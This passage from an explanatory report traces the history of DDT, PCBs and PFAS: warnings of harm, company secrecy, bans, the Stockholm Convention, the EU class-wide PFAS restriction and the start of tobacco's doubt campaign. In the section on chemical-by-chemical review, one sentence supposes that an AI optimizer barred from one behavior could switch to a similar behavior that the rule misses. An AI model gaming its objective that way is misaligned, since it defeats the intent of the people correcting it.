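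Defenders of DDT still dispute this decision. *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT (2020)*, a blog post that takes Ruckelshaus's side, quotes the commentator Steven Milloy's charge that he "ignored the decision of his own administrative law judge." The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) confirms that Sweeney, the examiner, wanted every cancellation withdrawn. But Ruckelshaus had the power to overrule him and answered his report in the opinion. Sweeney had accepted that DDT moves through the food chain and can harm useful animals, but he recommended keeping it because he concluded, as a "matter of law", that DDT did not cause cancer or birth defects and that the particular uses before him did not harm wildlife. In December 1973 a federal appeals court held that "substantial evidence" supported the ban.

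The EPA still allowed exceptions. In 1974 it let the Forest Service use DDT against a moth that was killing trees in the Northwest, because nothing else worked. But in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 2.25 million pounds of it on cotton.

### The substitutes and the return of the birds

Many cotton growers switched to organophosphates, insecticides that break down much faster than DDT but are far more poisonous to the people spraying them. Everyone at the hearings knew about this danger, and the DDT companies cited it as a reason to keep DDT in use. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban by six months, partly so that the EPA and the Department of Agriculture could teach farmers to handle the replacements. The switch was not regrettable substitution in the strict sense, because organophosphates are a different chemical family. It reduced the gradual harm to wildlife but increased the risk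 of immediate poisoning for farm workers, who had little say in it.

Governments later came to treat one of those organophosphates, chlorpyrifos, as a persistent pollutant too. In 2025 they agreed to eliminate it worldwide, but with 22 exemptions for continued use, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*.

Surveys found 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the lower 48 states in 1963, nearly 10,000 in 2007 and more than 71,000 in 2019. Peregrines had stopped breeding in the eastern United States by the mid-1960s, but the species recovered enough for the government to take it off the endangered list in 1999. Much of the recovery of both birds was due to the DDT ban, but breeders also released thousands of captive-bred peregrines, and laws against shooting eagles and destroying their nesting sites helped.

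### Did the ban cost lives to malaria?

Critics of the ban argue that it caused millions of deaths from malaria, mostly among African children. They are right that DDT could greatly reduce the disease. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, spraying the inside walls of houses helped reduce malaria from about 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government stopped spraying because the disease was almost gone, and by 1969 the country had more than half a million cases a year.

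The American order came after that epidemic, so it cannot have caused it. Nor did the order apply to malaria control anywhere, because Ruckelshaus exempted public-health uses and exports. American exports of DDT had fallen from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, before the ban took effect. The World Health Organization had given up its campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide in 1969, for reasons that included money, weak health services and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide.

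Resistance is the main weakness in the critics' argument. Mosquitoes that can survive DDT breed while the others die, so each round of spraying leaves a more resistant population. Malaria mosquitoes in Greece were showing resistance by 1951. When Sri Lanka resumed spraying, DDT worked less well than before, and the country switched insecticides in the 1970s. Farmers made this worse by spraying far larger amounts outdoors, where mosquito larvae grew in contaminated water. Malaria control needs up to 2 grams of DDT per square meter of wall, so a house with 200 square meters to treat needs up to 400 grams. The DDT that Louisiana requested for one season's cotton would have treated about 2.5 million such houses. Ending DDT's use on crops probably kept it effective against malaria for longer.

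The critics have a better case against the governments and aid agencies that later discouraged DDT even for indoor use. South Africa replaced it with other insecticides in 1996. A mosquito species resistant to the replacements returned, and reported malaria cases passed 60,000 in 2000. The country went back to DDT that year and cases fell sharply, although it also introduced better drugs at about the same time. The World Health Organization publicly endorsed indoor spraying with DDT in 2006. People in sprayed houses absorb some of the DDT, and in 2015 the organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans.

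The international treaty on persistent pollutants makes the same distinction between using DDT on farms and using it in houses. Countries may make and use DDT against disease-carrying insects if they have no equally effective alternative. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that many countries, especially in Africa, said they still needed it. The parties agreed that the need remains, though "only in a few specific settings", and will consider the need again at their next meeting.

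### PCBs, a fire-safety product

PCBs went on sale around 1930. They hardly burn and do not conduct electricity, so manufacturers used them in transformers and capacitors, where ordinary oil could explode. Manufacturers later added them to paint, sealants, carbonless copy paper and many other products. Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022) report in *Persistent Problem* that the American company Monsanto made more than half of the world's supply and knew PCBs were toxic soon after large-scale production began. Monsanto argued in its own documents that PCBs posed little risk inside sealed equipment, while it planned to sell them for many uses that would release them.

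The early evidence of harm came from workers. In 1936 employees of the Halowax Corporation in New York who had handled PCBs and chlorinated naphthalenes developed chloracne, a severe and lasting skin disease, and three died. Autopsies on two of them found badly damaged livers. Halowax asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate, and in 1937 he reported liver damage in rats that had inhaled or eaten such chemicals. The deaths alone could not establish which chemical had caused them, but they gave every manufacturer a reason to find out.

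For thirty years almost everyone treated PCBs as a workplace hazard. Then Søren Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm who was measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife, kept finding substances he could not identify. He also found them in museum feathers from an eagle that had died in 1944, before DDT was in general use, so they could not have come from DDT. In 1966 he announced that they were PCBs. He had found them in fish and eagles from the Baltic region and in hair from his own family, including his baby daughter.

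Two years later, people in western Japan began to suffer from chloracne, eye discharge and numbness. PCBs had leaked from a heating pipe into rice-bran oil at a food factory, and nearly 2,000 people fell ill with Yusho, or "oil disease". Some of the babies born to poisoned mothers had darkened skin. Several months before doctors recognized the illness, feed made with oil from the same factory killed hundreds of thousands of chickens, but nobody warned the public about the cooking oil. Later research attributed most of the damage to dibenzofurans, more toxic compounds that form when PCBs are heated. Yusho is therefore poor evidence about the effects of ordinary traces of PCBs in food. That evidence came later, from studies that linked exposure in the womb to learning and behavioral problems. In 1979 almost the same accident poisoned about 2,000 people in Taiwan.

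Rules followed fairly quickly once the contamination was public. Monsanto stopped selling PCBs for most open uses, such as paint, in the early 1970s. In 1973 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) told its members to restrict those uses. The US Congress ordered a ban in 1976, and the EPA's main rules took effect in 1979. The European Community limited PCBs to closed equipment in 1976 and ended new uses in the mid-1980s. Czechoslovakia, however, made PCBs until 1984 and restricted their use only in the 1990s. Melymuk and colleagues blame this late action for the PCB levels in Czech and Slovak mothers' breast milk, on average the highest in any industrialized country.

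### What remains, and the killer whales

According to Li and colleagues, banning a sprayed pesticide ends new releases almost immediately, whereas industrial chemicals leak from products and waste for decades after production stops. They estimate that factories made about 4.5 million tonnes of DDT, all of which entered the environment, and about 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs, of which 29 percent had escaped by 2020. They expect another 25,000 tonnes of PCBs to escape by 2100 if countries manage their waste as they do now. All these figures are rough, and actual releases could differ from the estimates by a factor of several.

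The PCBs that have not escaped are still a problem because people diluted them. Mixing and careless handling turned 1.3 million tonnes of pure PCBs into about 17 million tonnes of contaminated oil, equipment and soil, and Melymuk and colleagues estimate that more than 10 million tonnes remain. Much of this material is in countries that cannot destroy it safely. Owners in Malawi drained suspect transformers onto the ground before anyone could test them. In Ghana, people used PCB oil in beauty creams and to lubricate sewing machines.

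After the bans, levels in air, water and short-lived animals fell rapidly, but the decline has since slowed. Killer whales are among the worst affected because they live for decades, eat at the top of a long food chain and pass PCBs to their calves in milk. A female loses much of her load through her milk, so her first calf gets an especially large dose. In 2018 a team led by Jean-Pierre Desforges modeled how PCBs would affect reproduction and immunity in 19 populations over the next hundred years. In the model, more than half of the populations were at risk of collapse, mainly those near industrial regions or feeding on seals and other large prey. The large populations around Antarctica and in other remote waters are much cleaner, so the share of all killer whales at risk is smaller. The projection also depends on laboratory results from other species, because nobody can run such experiments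 on whales. It implies that the largest effects on some populations could come more than a century after the first warning.

### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

A national ban cannot protect a country from chemicals that arrive in air, water and food. In 1995 the United Nations Environment Programme called for an assessment of twelve persistent pollutants. Governments negotiated the Stockholm Convention between 1998 and 2000 and adopted it in May 2001, and it took effect on 17 May 2004.

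The first twelve substances were the insecticides aldrin, chlordane, DDT, dieldrin, endrin, heptachlor, mirex and toxaphene; the industrial chemicals PCBs and hexachlorobenzene; and dioxins and furans, which are by-products of burning and industry. Most rich countries had already stopped making the ones produced intentionally. The treaty puts each substance on one or more of three lists: elimination, restriction (which includes DDT) and reduction of unintentional production.

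Any member country can nominate another chemical. A committee of 31 experts then reviews it in three steps, each of which typically takes a year.

1. The committee compares the chemical with four screening criteria. It must persist, for example with a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil. It must build up in living things, which a bioconcentration factor above 5,000 would show. There must also be evidence that it travels long distances and that it can do harm.
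2. The committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause serious enough harm to justify global action. The treaty applies the precautionary principle at this step.
3. The committee weighs the possible controls, including their costs and the available substitutes, and recommends what the member countries should do.

The countries decide at a conference held every two years. All three chemicals they added in 2025 had been nominated in 2021. A listing takes effect a year after formal notice, so even a proposal that meets no serious delay takes about five years to become binding. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking and plastics, spent ten years in review before the conference listed them in 2017. A country can opt out of a new listing, whereas an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party after six months.

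Chasek explains that the work became harder once the committee moved from "dead" chemicals to "live" ones that companies still sell. The conference sometimes grants more exemptions, or longer ones, than the experts recommended. In 2025 it even reopened the listing of a plastics additive called UV-328 to add an exemption for aircraft sealants, two years after agreeing to eliminate it. (The treaty also covers PFOS and PFOA, two of the chemicals in the next section.)

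Reviewing chemicals one at a time also allows regrettable substitution, in which a similar harmful chemical replaces a restricted one. Eight years after the conference listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, it listed the medium-chain version, which has many of the same uses. Between 2005 and 2025 the countries added 25 substances to the original twelve. Revising an AI system's objective by forbidding one behavior at a time could have the same problem, since the optimizer could switch to a similar behavior that the rule doesn't cover.

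The treaty has had success with the original pollutants. Chasek reports that their levels in air and in people have fallen or stayed low, although some of the national bans responsible came before the treaty.

### The PCB deadlines

The Convention gave countries until 2025 to stop using equipment that contains PCBs and until 2028 to manage the waste safely, which mostly means burning it at very high temperatures. Harte (2025), in *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs in line with the Stockholm Convention*, quotes the soft wording of the duty, which is to make "determined efforts".

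Most countries are not meeting these goals. During the 2025 conference, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both goals seemed out of reach, with 30 percent of countries on track. Melymuk and colleagues had found the same share three years earlier, when only 23 countries had achieved safe management and 34 more were making progress. The conference urged countries to meet their obligations but did not change the deadlines. In December 2025, Harte, an official at the treaty's secretariat, listed the next global progress report as still under development. UNITAR's *Making visible the legacy of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)* webinars were preparing countries for a round of national reports in 2026.

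From 2000 to 2016 the world eliminated about 200,000 tonnes of contaminated material a year. Meeting the 2028 goal would have required eliminating about a million tonnes a year after that. At the earlier rate, eliminating 10 million tonnes would take 50 years. Internationally funded projects have cost about $5,000 per tonne, including training, which would put the cost of eliminating 10 million tonnes at around $50 billion. Those projects had received about $450 million by 2022. Producers have paid only through legal settlements, so most of the cost falls on governments and the equipment's current owners.

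Firm deadlines enforced by inspectors seem to work where a country can afford them. Toronto had about 424 tonnes of pure PCBs in 2006 and less than one tonne ten years later, after Canada set end-of-use dates. The United States, which used more PCBs than any other country, never joined the Convention and has no national deadline for eliminating them. Melymuk and colleagues estimate that the PCBs in its registered transformers fell by only about 3 percent in roughly 15 years. The true figure is uncertain because the register is so incomplete. It listed 20,130 transformers, but disposal records show that owners got rid of more than 180,000 over the same period.

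### The dates of the two cases

| Event | DDT | PCBs |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Early 1940s; American civilian sales 1945 | About 1930 |
| First credible warning | 1945 | 1936 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 1969, after the feeding experiments on birds | About 1970, after Jensen's discovery and Yusho |
| First binding rule | United States 1967, for some uses; nearly all crops 1972 | OECD 1973, for open uses; United States 1979 |
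| Near-complete end of use | American farms 1972; still in use against malaria | Not yet; treaty goal for equipment was 2025 |
| Recovery | Birds of prey: about 25 to 35 years; soil: decades | Killer whales: possibly more than a century |

For DDT, the recognition delay was 24 years and the decision delay was about minus 2 years, because the Department of Agriculture canceled the first uses before the experiments settled the question. The phase-out on American farms took another 5 years. For PCBs, the recognition delay was about 34 years and the decision delay was 3 years, or 9 in the United States. The phase-out has lasted more than 50 years. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* treats the evidence of the 1930s as already convincing. On that reading, almost all the time before the bans was decision delay, and governments and manufacturers waited for proof they could have obtained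 much earlier.

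## PFAS, a correction still under way

Governments agreed long ago to get rid of PCBs and are behind schedule, but with PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or "forever chemicals") they are still deciding how much to ban. Manufacturers have made PFAS since the 1940s, and the two largest American producers had evidence of harm decades before the public did. Rules now cover a small number of these chemicals, and most of the others remain legal.

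### The carbon-fluorine bond

PFAS contain carbon chains with fluorine atoms where most organic molecules have hydrogen. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* page describes the carbon-fluorine bond as one of the strongest in organic chemistry. Breaking it takes about a sixth more energy than breaking a carbon-hydrogen bond. The fluorine atoms also shield the carbon chain, so sunlight, bacteria and the body's enzymes can do little to break it down.

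The same chain repels both water and oil, which is why manufacturers wanted it. DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8 after its eight carbon atoms, to keep Teflon particles suspended in water during manufacturing. PFOS, which also has eight carbons, came from the chemistry behind 3M's Scotchgard fabric protector and from firefighting foams that spread a thin film over burning fuel. Manufacturers use other PFAS to make food packaging, rain jackets, cosmetics, ski wax, medical devices and computer chips.

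People take in PFAS mainly through food and drinking water, and to a lesser extent through the air. Unlike DDT and PCBs, PFOS and PFOA hardly dissolve in fat and instead attach to proteins in the blood and liver. Fish can shed PFOS through their gills, so its bioconcentration factor falls below the threshold of 5,000 in the Stockholm Convention's screening test. The treaty's experts still concluded that PFOS builds up in living things, because it reaches high levels in seals, polar bears and other animals that breathe air.

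In humans, the half-life of PFOS is about five years. With a constant daily intake, the amount in the body levels off at the intake multiplied by the half-life and divided by 0.69, or about 2,600 days' worth of intake for PFOS. A chemical with a half-life of one month would level off at about 43 days' worth. That difference later made shorter-chain PFAS look like good replacements.

### What 3M and DuPont knew

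In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared what the two companies wrote privately with what scientists had published. They read all 39 documents in a University of California collection, dated 1961 to 2006, and checked each for six strategies that earlier studies had found in tobacco, drug and other companies. Their search of a medical database for papers on PFAS toxicity returned 595 results for 1940 to 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980.

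| Year | What the companies had found |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Teflon dispersing agents enlarge rats' livers at low doses (DuPont) |
| 1970 | C8 is "highly toxic when inhaled" (DuPont) |
| 1978 | Liver tests are borderline high in 60 percent of 31 exposed workers (DuPont) |
| 1979 | Two dogs die after a single dose of PFOA's ammonium salt (DuPont) |
| 1981 | Two of eight babies born to exposed workers have eye or facial defects (DuPont) |
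| 1990 | C8 causes testicular tumors in rats (DuPont) |

DuPont had the workers' liver tests rerun at two laboratories, which agreed on the trends but set different upper limits for "normal". The company used the higher limit and decided that it had no conclusive evidence of a health problem. In 1980 the two companies prepared a memo that compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt. A year later DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8, presented this as a precaution, and did not tell its workers about the two babies.

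Eight births are far too few to show that C8 caused the defects, and a much larger investigation later found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects. The case against DuPont is that it had a worrying result and an animal study that raised the same concern, and kept both from the people who could have investigated further. Meanwhile, doctors were openly debating a different danger, the fumes from overheated Teflon. 3M also knew the chemicals were getting into the environment. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reports that 3M researchers found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s.

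The 39 documents are a small and partial selection, because they came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first sued DuPont over PFAS. They can establish that the companies knew certain things by certain dates, but they are weaker evidence of how often the companies behaved this way. Gaber and colleagues found signs of four of the six strategies, mostly the withholding of unfavorable results. They describe the industry's influence as "marked more by the production of silence than by the manufacture of doubt". (A later section compares such tactics across industries.)

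Bilott's first client was a West Virginia farmer named Tennant, whose suit showed that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, which seeped into the Ohio River and local drinking water. In 2004 the EPA charged the company with violating the Toxic Substances Control Act by failing to report what it knew. DuPont settled for $16.45 million, less than 2 percent of what it earned each year from products that depended on PFOA.

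### The monkey study that nobody followed up

In 1978 a laboratory working for industry gave PFOA to rhesus monkeys for 90 days and found damage to their bone marrow, spleens and lymph nodes, all parts of the immune system. A parallel experiment with PFOS ended early because monkeys died at every dose. *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) notes that a short review mentioned the studies in 1980, but that the EPA did not receive the full reports until 2000.

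In 1992, a doctoral student found that PFOA production workers with more of the chemical in their blood had fewer white blood cells, and he noted that nobody had followed up the monkey study. He drafted an article on the finding but never published it. A company document that surfaced in a lawsuit reads, "We're working with [him] regarding some of the wording".

Disclosure did not help much at first. In 2009 both the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority assessed PFOA and PFOS without citing the monkey study, although it had been available for nine years. Researchers who saw immune damage in mice did not cite it either. In 2012 a study of children in the Faroe Islands found that a doubling of PFAS exposure was associated with up to 50 percent fewer antibodies after routine vaccinations.

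Grandjean used the children's results to estimate the blood level at which the effect begins, and most people were already above it. One objection was that the study had no unexposed comparison group, but no such group exists, for the same reason Kehoe could not find people free of lead. It is less certain whether fewer antibodies mean more illness. Some studies link PFAS to more frequent fevers and colds in children. A Danish study found no increase in hospital stays for infections, although its own team later questioned the blood measurements.

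Grandjean helped run the Faroe study and was an expert witness for Minnesota when it sued 3M, so he has a side in the dispute, but the dates come from documents that others can check. American regulators disagreed over the immune evidence. According to *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water*, New Jersey based its PFOS limit on immune suppression in animals, which the EPA had declined to do, citing a lack of data on human doses and on low doses in animals. In 2020, 42 years after the monkey study, the European Food Safety Authority used children's vaccine responses to set a tolerable intake for four PFAS.

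### The C8 health studies

The largest body of evidence on PFOA in people came out of a legal settlement. Residents near DuPont's plant in West Virginia sued in 2002 over their drinking water, and the company agreed to pay for health research. Over about a year in 2005 and 2006, some 69,000 people from six water districts answered questionnaires and gave blood. Each could receive $400 for taking part. Their median PFOA level was 28 micrograms per liter, about seven times the typical level for Americans at the time.

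Both sides then chose three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to decide which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA. The settlement defined a probable link as a connection that was more likely than not among the residents. DuPont agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any linked disease, and residents gave up claims over diseases without a link. Both sides therefore committed to accept the panel's findings before knowing what they would be.

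A single blood sample gives little information about a person's exposure in 1975, so the panel's researchers estimated each person's PFOA blood level year by year. They combined the plant's emission records, models of how PFOA moved through air, river and groundwater, and each person's history of addresses and water sources. In the main cancer study, they followed about 32,000 people, including former plant workers, and compared those with higher and lower estimated exposure.

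In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links to six conditions: high cholesterol, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high blood pressure in pregnancy, kidney cancer and testicular cancer. It found no probable link to dozens of others, including most cancers. The rate of testicular cancer was about three times as high in the most exposed quarter as in the least exposed quarter, but this was based on few cases. The rate of kidney cancer was about 60 percent higher, a difference that chance could explain. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. It relied mainly on animal experiments and on how PFOA acts in the body, and still considered the direct evidence from human cancers limited.

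By 2017 more than 3,500 people had brought injury claims based on the panel's findings, and the settlements came to $670.7 million, or about $190,000 per claimant. None of this would have happened without the farmer's lawsuit, because no health agency had been looking for PFOA in the region's water.

### From eight carbons to six and four

3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. A DuPont lawyer explained in an email that the chemical was "too persistent in the environment and gets into our blood". Production in the United States ended in 2002. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight companies to voluntarily phase out PFOA and related chemicals with longer chains, and they finished by the end of 2015.

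These two phase-outs reduced exposure to the chemicals they targeted. Between 1999 and 2018, the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent and that of PFOA by more than 70 percent. But the companies still wanted a chemical that repelled water and oil, and the easiest replacements were other PFAS. 3M rebuilt Scotchgard around PFBS, which has four carbon atoms. DuPont replaced PFOA with a six-carbon compound it called GenX.

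| Substance | Carbon atoms | Half-life in human blood | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 8 | About 5 years | European Union 2006; Stockholm Convention 2009 |
| PFOA | 8 | About 3 years | European Union 2017; Stockholm Convention 2019 |
| PFHxS | 6 | 5 to 8 years | Stockholm Convention 2022 |
| Long-chain acids | 9 to 21 | Years, where anyone has measured it | Stockholm Convention 2025 |
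| PFHxA | 6 | About a month | European Union 2024, for some uses |
| PFBS | 4 | About a month | No treaty listing |
| GenX | 6 | Probably days | No treaty listing |

The clearest regrettable substitution in the table is PFHxS, which some manufacturers used in place of PFOS although it stays in the body at least as long. PFBS and GenX are harder to judge. The body clears them much faster, so the same daily intake leaves far less in the blood, but they last about as long in the environment as the chemicals they replaced and move through soil and water more easily. The carbon filters that water companies use to remove PFOA are less effective at removing short-chain PFAS.

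GenX became a public issue after researchers reported that it averaged more than 600 parts per trillion in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, the source of Wilmington's drinking water. DuPont's own tests had found tumors in rats given GenX, in some of the same organs as in rats given PFOA. Some of the pollution dated from before GenX replaced PFOA, because the plant had released GenX as a by-product of another process since about 1980.

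Critics often say that regulators steered companies toward shorter-chain PFAS. The EPA's program defined the problem by chain length, and the agency reviewed and approved shorter chains as replacements while the phase-out was under way. A manufacturer could keep most of its process if it removed two carbon atoms, but had to redesign its product if it stopped using PFAS altogether. There was also little evidence against the new chemicals, because nobody had studied them for long. Grandjean blames the habit of treating untested chemicals as safe.

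The criticism is partly right. Companies would probably have preferred close relatives under any rule because these work best in existing products, and their shorter half-lives were a real reason to think them safer. But the rules determined which relatives were available. Makers of firefighting foam and rain jackets have since found ways to do without fluorine for many uses, and a rule covering the whole family would have given them a reason to look for them earlier.

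### One chemical at a time

Suppose a factory releases 10 tonnes a year of a chemical that never breaks down. Regulators ban it after 15 years, and the factory switches to a related chemical that lasts as long. Regulators take 15 years to ban that one too, and another 15 to ban its replacement. After 45 years the environment contains 450 tonnes, the same amount as without any regulation. Each ban stopped the factory from releasing the chemical it covered, but a test for any one of the three would find only a third of the total.

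There are far too many PFAS for the European Union to restrict them one at a time. *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), a review by the European Court of Auditors, puts the number at around 10,000, with more than 1,400 in use. Other counts reach about 14,000 because definitions differ. The auditors found that restricting a single PFAS takes the European Union five years on average. At that rate, restricting 1,400 substances one after another would take 7,000 years, and running fifty procedures at once would still take 140.

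Hazard data are even scarcer. European law is supposed to follow the principle of "no data, no market", under which a company must supply safety information before it sells a chemical. The European Court of Auditors concluded that this principle has remained largely theoretical for most PFAS. It also found that restricting one PFAS often leads companies to substitute another already on the market.

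In 2015 more than 200 scientists signed the Madrid Statement, which called for limits on PFAS as a class. They argued that if a chemical never breaks down and factories keep releasing it, its concentration can only rise. It may eventually do harm at a level nobody has tested, and by then nobody can remove it. Opponents reply that the class is too varied for a single rule. It includes gases, small acids that dissolve in water, and solid plastics such as Teflon, whose molecules are generally too large to enter cells. That is a good argument about the finished plastic, but not about the PFOA and GenX that manufacturers used to make it.

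A class-wide ban with listed exceptions also changes the default for substances regulators know nothing about. Under such a ban, a new PFAS is illegal until somebody shows a need for it, whereas a list of banned chemicals leaves it legal until somebody proves harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant has a similar default, and similar difficulties, because someone has to work out which changes to permit.

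### The European proposal

In July 2021, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway registered their intention to propose a class-wide restriction on PFAS, and they submitted the proposal in January 2023. It would ban the manufacture, sale and use of all PFAS that do not fully degrade, apart from listed exceptions. The Commission adopted a separate restriction on PFAS in firefighting foams in October 2025.

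De la Flor Tejero (2026), in *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, describes how the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) is evaluating the proposed restriction. A first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, and the five countries behind the proposal revised it in June 2025 to cover eight more sectors. The agency's risk committee reported on 2 March 2026 that existing rules do not control emissions well enough. It wanted any company exempt from the restriction to have a plan for managing its PFAS, label its products and report its PFAS use.

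A second committee weighs costs against benefits. In its draft opinion of 10 March, it supported a ban with exceptions for particular uses, but could not conclude whether the extra duties for exempt companies were proportionate and had some doubts about enforcing them. Neither committee assessed the eight added sectors in detail, and the second recommended temporarily exempting all uses in those sectors. The second committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, nearly five and a half years after the registration, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

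The ban is not yet law. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that new legislation is planned for early 2027 and that the member states must then vote on it. The five countries originally proposed an 18-month transition and further exemptions of 5 or 12 years. If lawmakers kept those periods and the rule took effect in 2028, the general ban would begin in 2029 and the 12-year exemptions would end in 2041.

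The Court of Auditors told the Commission to speed up the decision by 2027 and to streamline its procedures by 2029. It blamed the slowness partly on the proposal's exceptional breadth, and found that no new procedure to restrict individual PFAS had begun since the five countries submitted the proposal. This is a drawback of relying on one large rule. Still, the committees examined thousands of chemicals in little more time than the European Union usually needs to restrict one. Enforcement may be the weaker point, since a third of the member states made no targeted checks on existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

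### The case for exemptions

Some PFAS are very hard to replace. Surgeons implant artificial blood vessels made from a form of Teflon, chip factories use PFAS to print fine circuits, and chemical plants need seals that survive hot acid. An engineer who finds an alternative may spend years testing and certifying it. A rushed substitute in an aircraft or a heart implant could kill people sooner than the PFAS would.

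ECHA's cost committee accepted this reasoning. SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS* (2026) summarizes the committee's view that certain uses should continue where an immediate ban would do more harm than good. Mondaq's *ECHA publishes updated PFAS REACH restriction proposal* explains that the 2025 revision considered exemptions of up to 20 years for spare parts in long-lived equipment such as aircraft, because owners would otherwise have to scrap working machines. Companies and other organizations sent most of the 3,511 comments on the draft opinion. That shows how many of them have something at stake, but each claim that no substitute exists needs to be checked on its merits.

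Exemptions carry a known risk. Factories used and leaked far more of the feedstocks exempted under the ozone treaty than its negotiators expected. The reporting requirements that the risk committee wants would at least show whether the same was happening with PFAS.

### American drinking water

In 2016 the EPA advised that water with up to 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS combined was safe to drink for a lifetime. In 2022, after taking the vaccine studies into account, it issued an interim figure of 0.004 for PFOA alone, 17,500 times lower. Both figures were advisory, and the first enforceable national limits came in April 2024, at 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, which is about the lowest level that laboratories can measure reliably. The EPA also set limits of 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, GenX and PFNA, and a combined limit for mixtures of these three and PFBS.

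Water companies had until 2029 to comply. In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give companies until 2031 to meet them, and that it intended to withdraw and reconsider the other limits. Manufacturers had already stopped making PFOA and PFOS in the United States, so the plan would keep the limits on the old chemicals while dropping those on their replacements, GenX and PFBS. The withdrawal is legally contentious because the Safe Drinking Water Act requires a revised standard to protect health at least as well as the previous one.

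### What the pollution costs

A European Commission study published on 29 January 2026 estimated that PFAS would cost Europe about €440 billion by 2050 if contamination continued at current levels. The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050* reports that this includes health and environmental damage and the cleanup of water and soil. The health estimate covers only a few PFAS that are already regulated. RFI (2026) gives an upper figure of €1.7 trillion. Much of the range depends on how thorough the cleanup is assumed to be, and *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026) notes that more ambitious goals would raise the cost sharply.

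Such studies usually estimate health costs by multiplying three numbers: the cases of a disease, the share due to exposure and the cost of each case. The share is the least certain. Suppose a tenth of the population has high exposure, which raises the risk of a disease by half. For every 100 cases that would have occurred without PFAS, 105 now occur, so about 5 percent of cases are due to exposure. If exposure actually raises the risk by only a quarter, the share falls to about 2.4 percent and the estimated cost roughly halves.

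The choice of diseases affects the estimates even more. A 2019 study for the Nordic Council of Ministers estimated Europe's health costs alone at €52 to 84 billion a year, or more than a trillion euros over 25 years. More than half of that came from deaths in communities with elevated exposure, such as those with contaminated drinking water, and that share depends on a rough assumption about how many people live there. The Commission's lower figure leaves out almost all of the thousands of PFAS that nobody has studied, so neither total is a reliable estimate of the true cost.

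In 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. The next year, it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.2 billion.

### The dates so far

| Event | PFOS | PFOA | PFAS as a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Late 1940s | Late 1940s | 1940s |
| First credible warning | 1978, not public until 2000 | 1970, inside DuPont | 2015 |
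| Accepted evidence of harm | 2002, in an OECD review | 2012 | March 2026, by ECHA's risk committee; still disputed |
| First binding rule | European Union 2006 | European Union 2017 | Open; European proposal due in 2027 |
| Near-complete end of use | United States 2002; some uses remain elsewhere | United States 2015; some uses remain elsewhere | Open |
| Recovery | Blood: one to two decades; environment: open | Blood: about a decade; environment: open | Open |

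The recognition delay was 42 years for PFOA and 24 years for PFOS, and the decision delays were 5 and 4 years. Because outsiders could not act on evidence they had not seen, the recognition delays can also be measured from 2000, when the EPA received the monkey studies. They are then 12 years for PFOA and 2 years for PFOS. For PFAS as a class, the recognition delay was about 11 years if one accepts the European committee's judgment, and the decision delay has just begun.

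## How industries manufactured doubt, and how much delay it explains

3M and DuPont could keep quiet about PFAS for decades because hardly anyone else was studying the chemicals. Cigarette makers did not have that option, since independent researchers had published evidence linking smoking to cancer. The companies turned instead to manufactured doubt, an interested party's deliberate effort to make established evidence of harm look unsettled. Tobacco is the best-documented example because of lawsuits.

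### Cigarettes and the committee of 1954

Americans smoked about 50 cigarettes per adult a year in 1900 and more than 4,000 by the early 1960s. Lung cancer, once rare, increased a few decades after smoking did. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the early evidence to a 1939 paper by two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey. In 1950, larger studies in the United States and Britain compared hospital patients with and without lung cancer and found many more heavy smokers among those with the disease.

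The public took notice in December 1952, when *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton". A year later, researchers in New York reported that mice developed tumors after having cigarette tar painted on their skin. In December 1953, the heads of six tobacco companies met with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its founder, John Hill, persuaded them that sponsoring research would serve them better than avoiding it.

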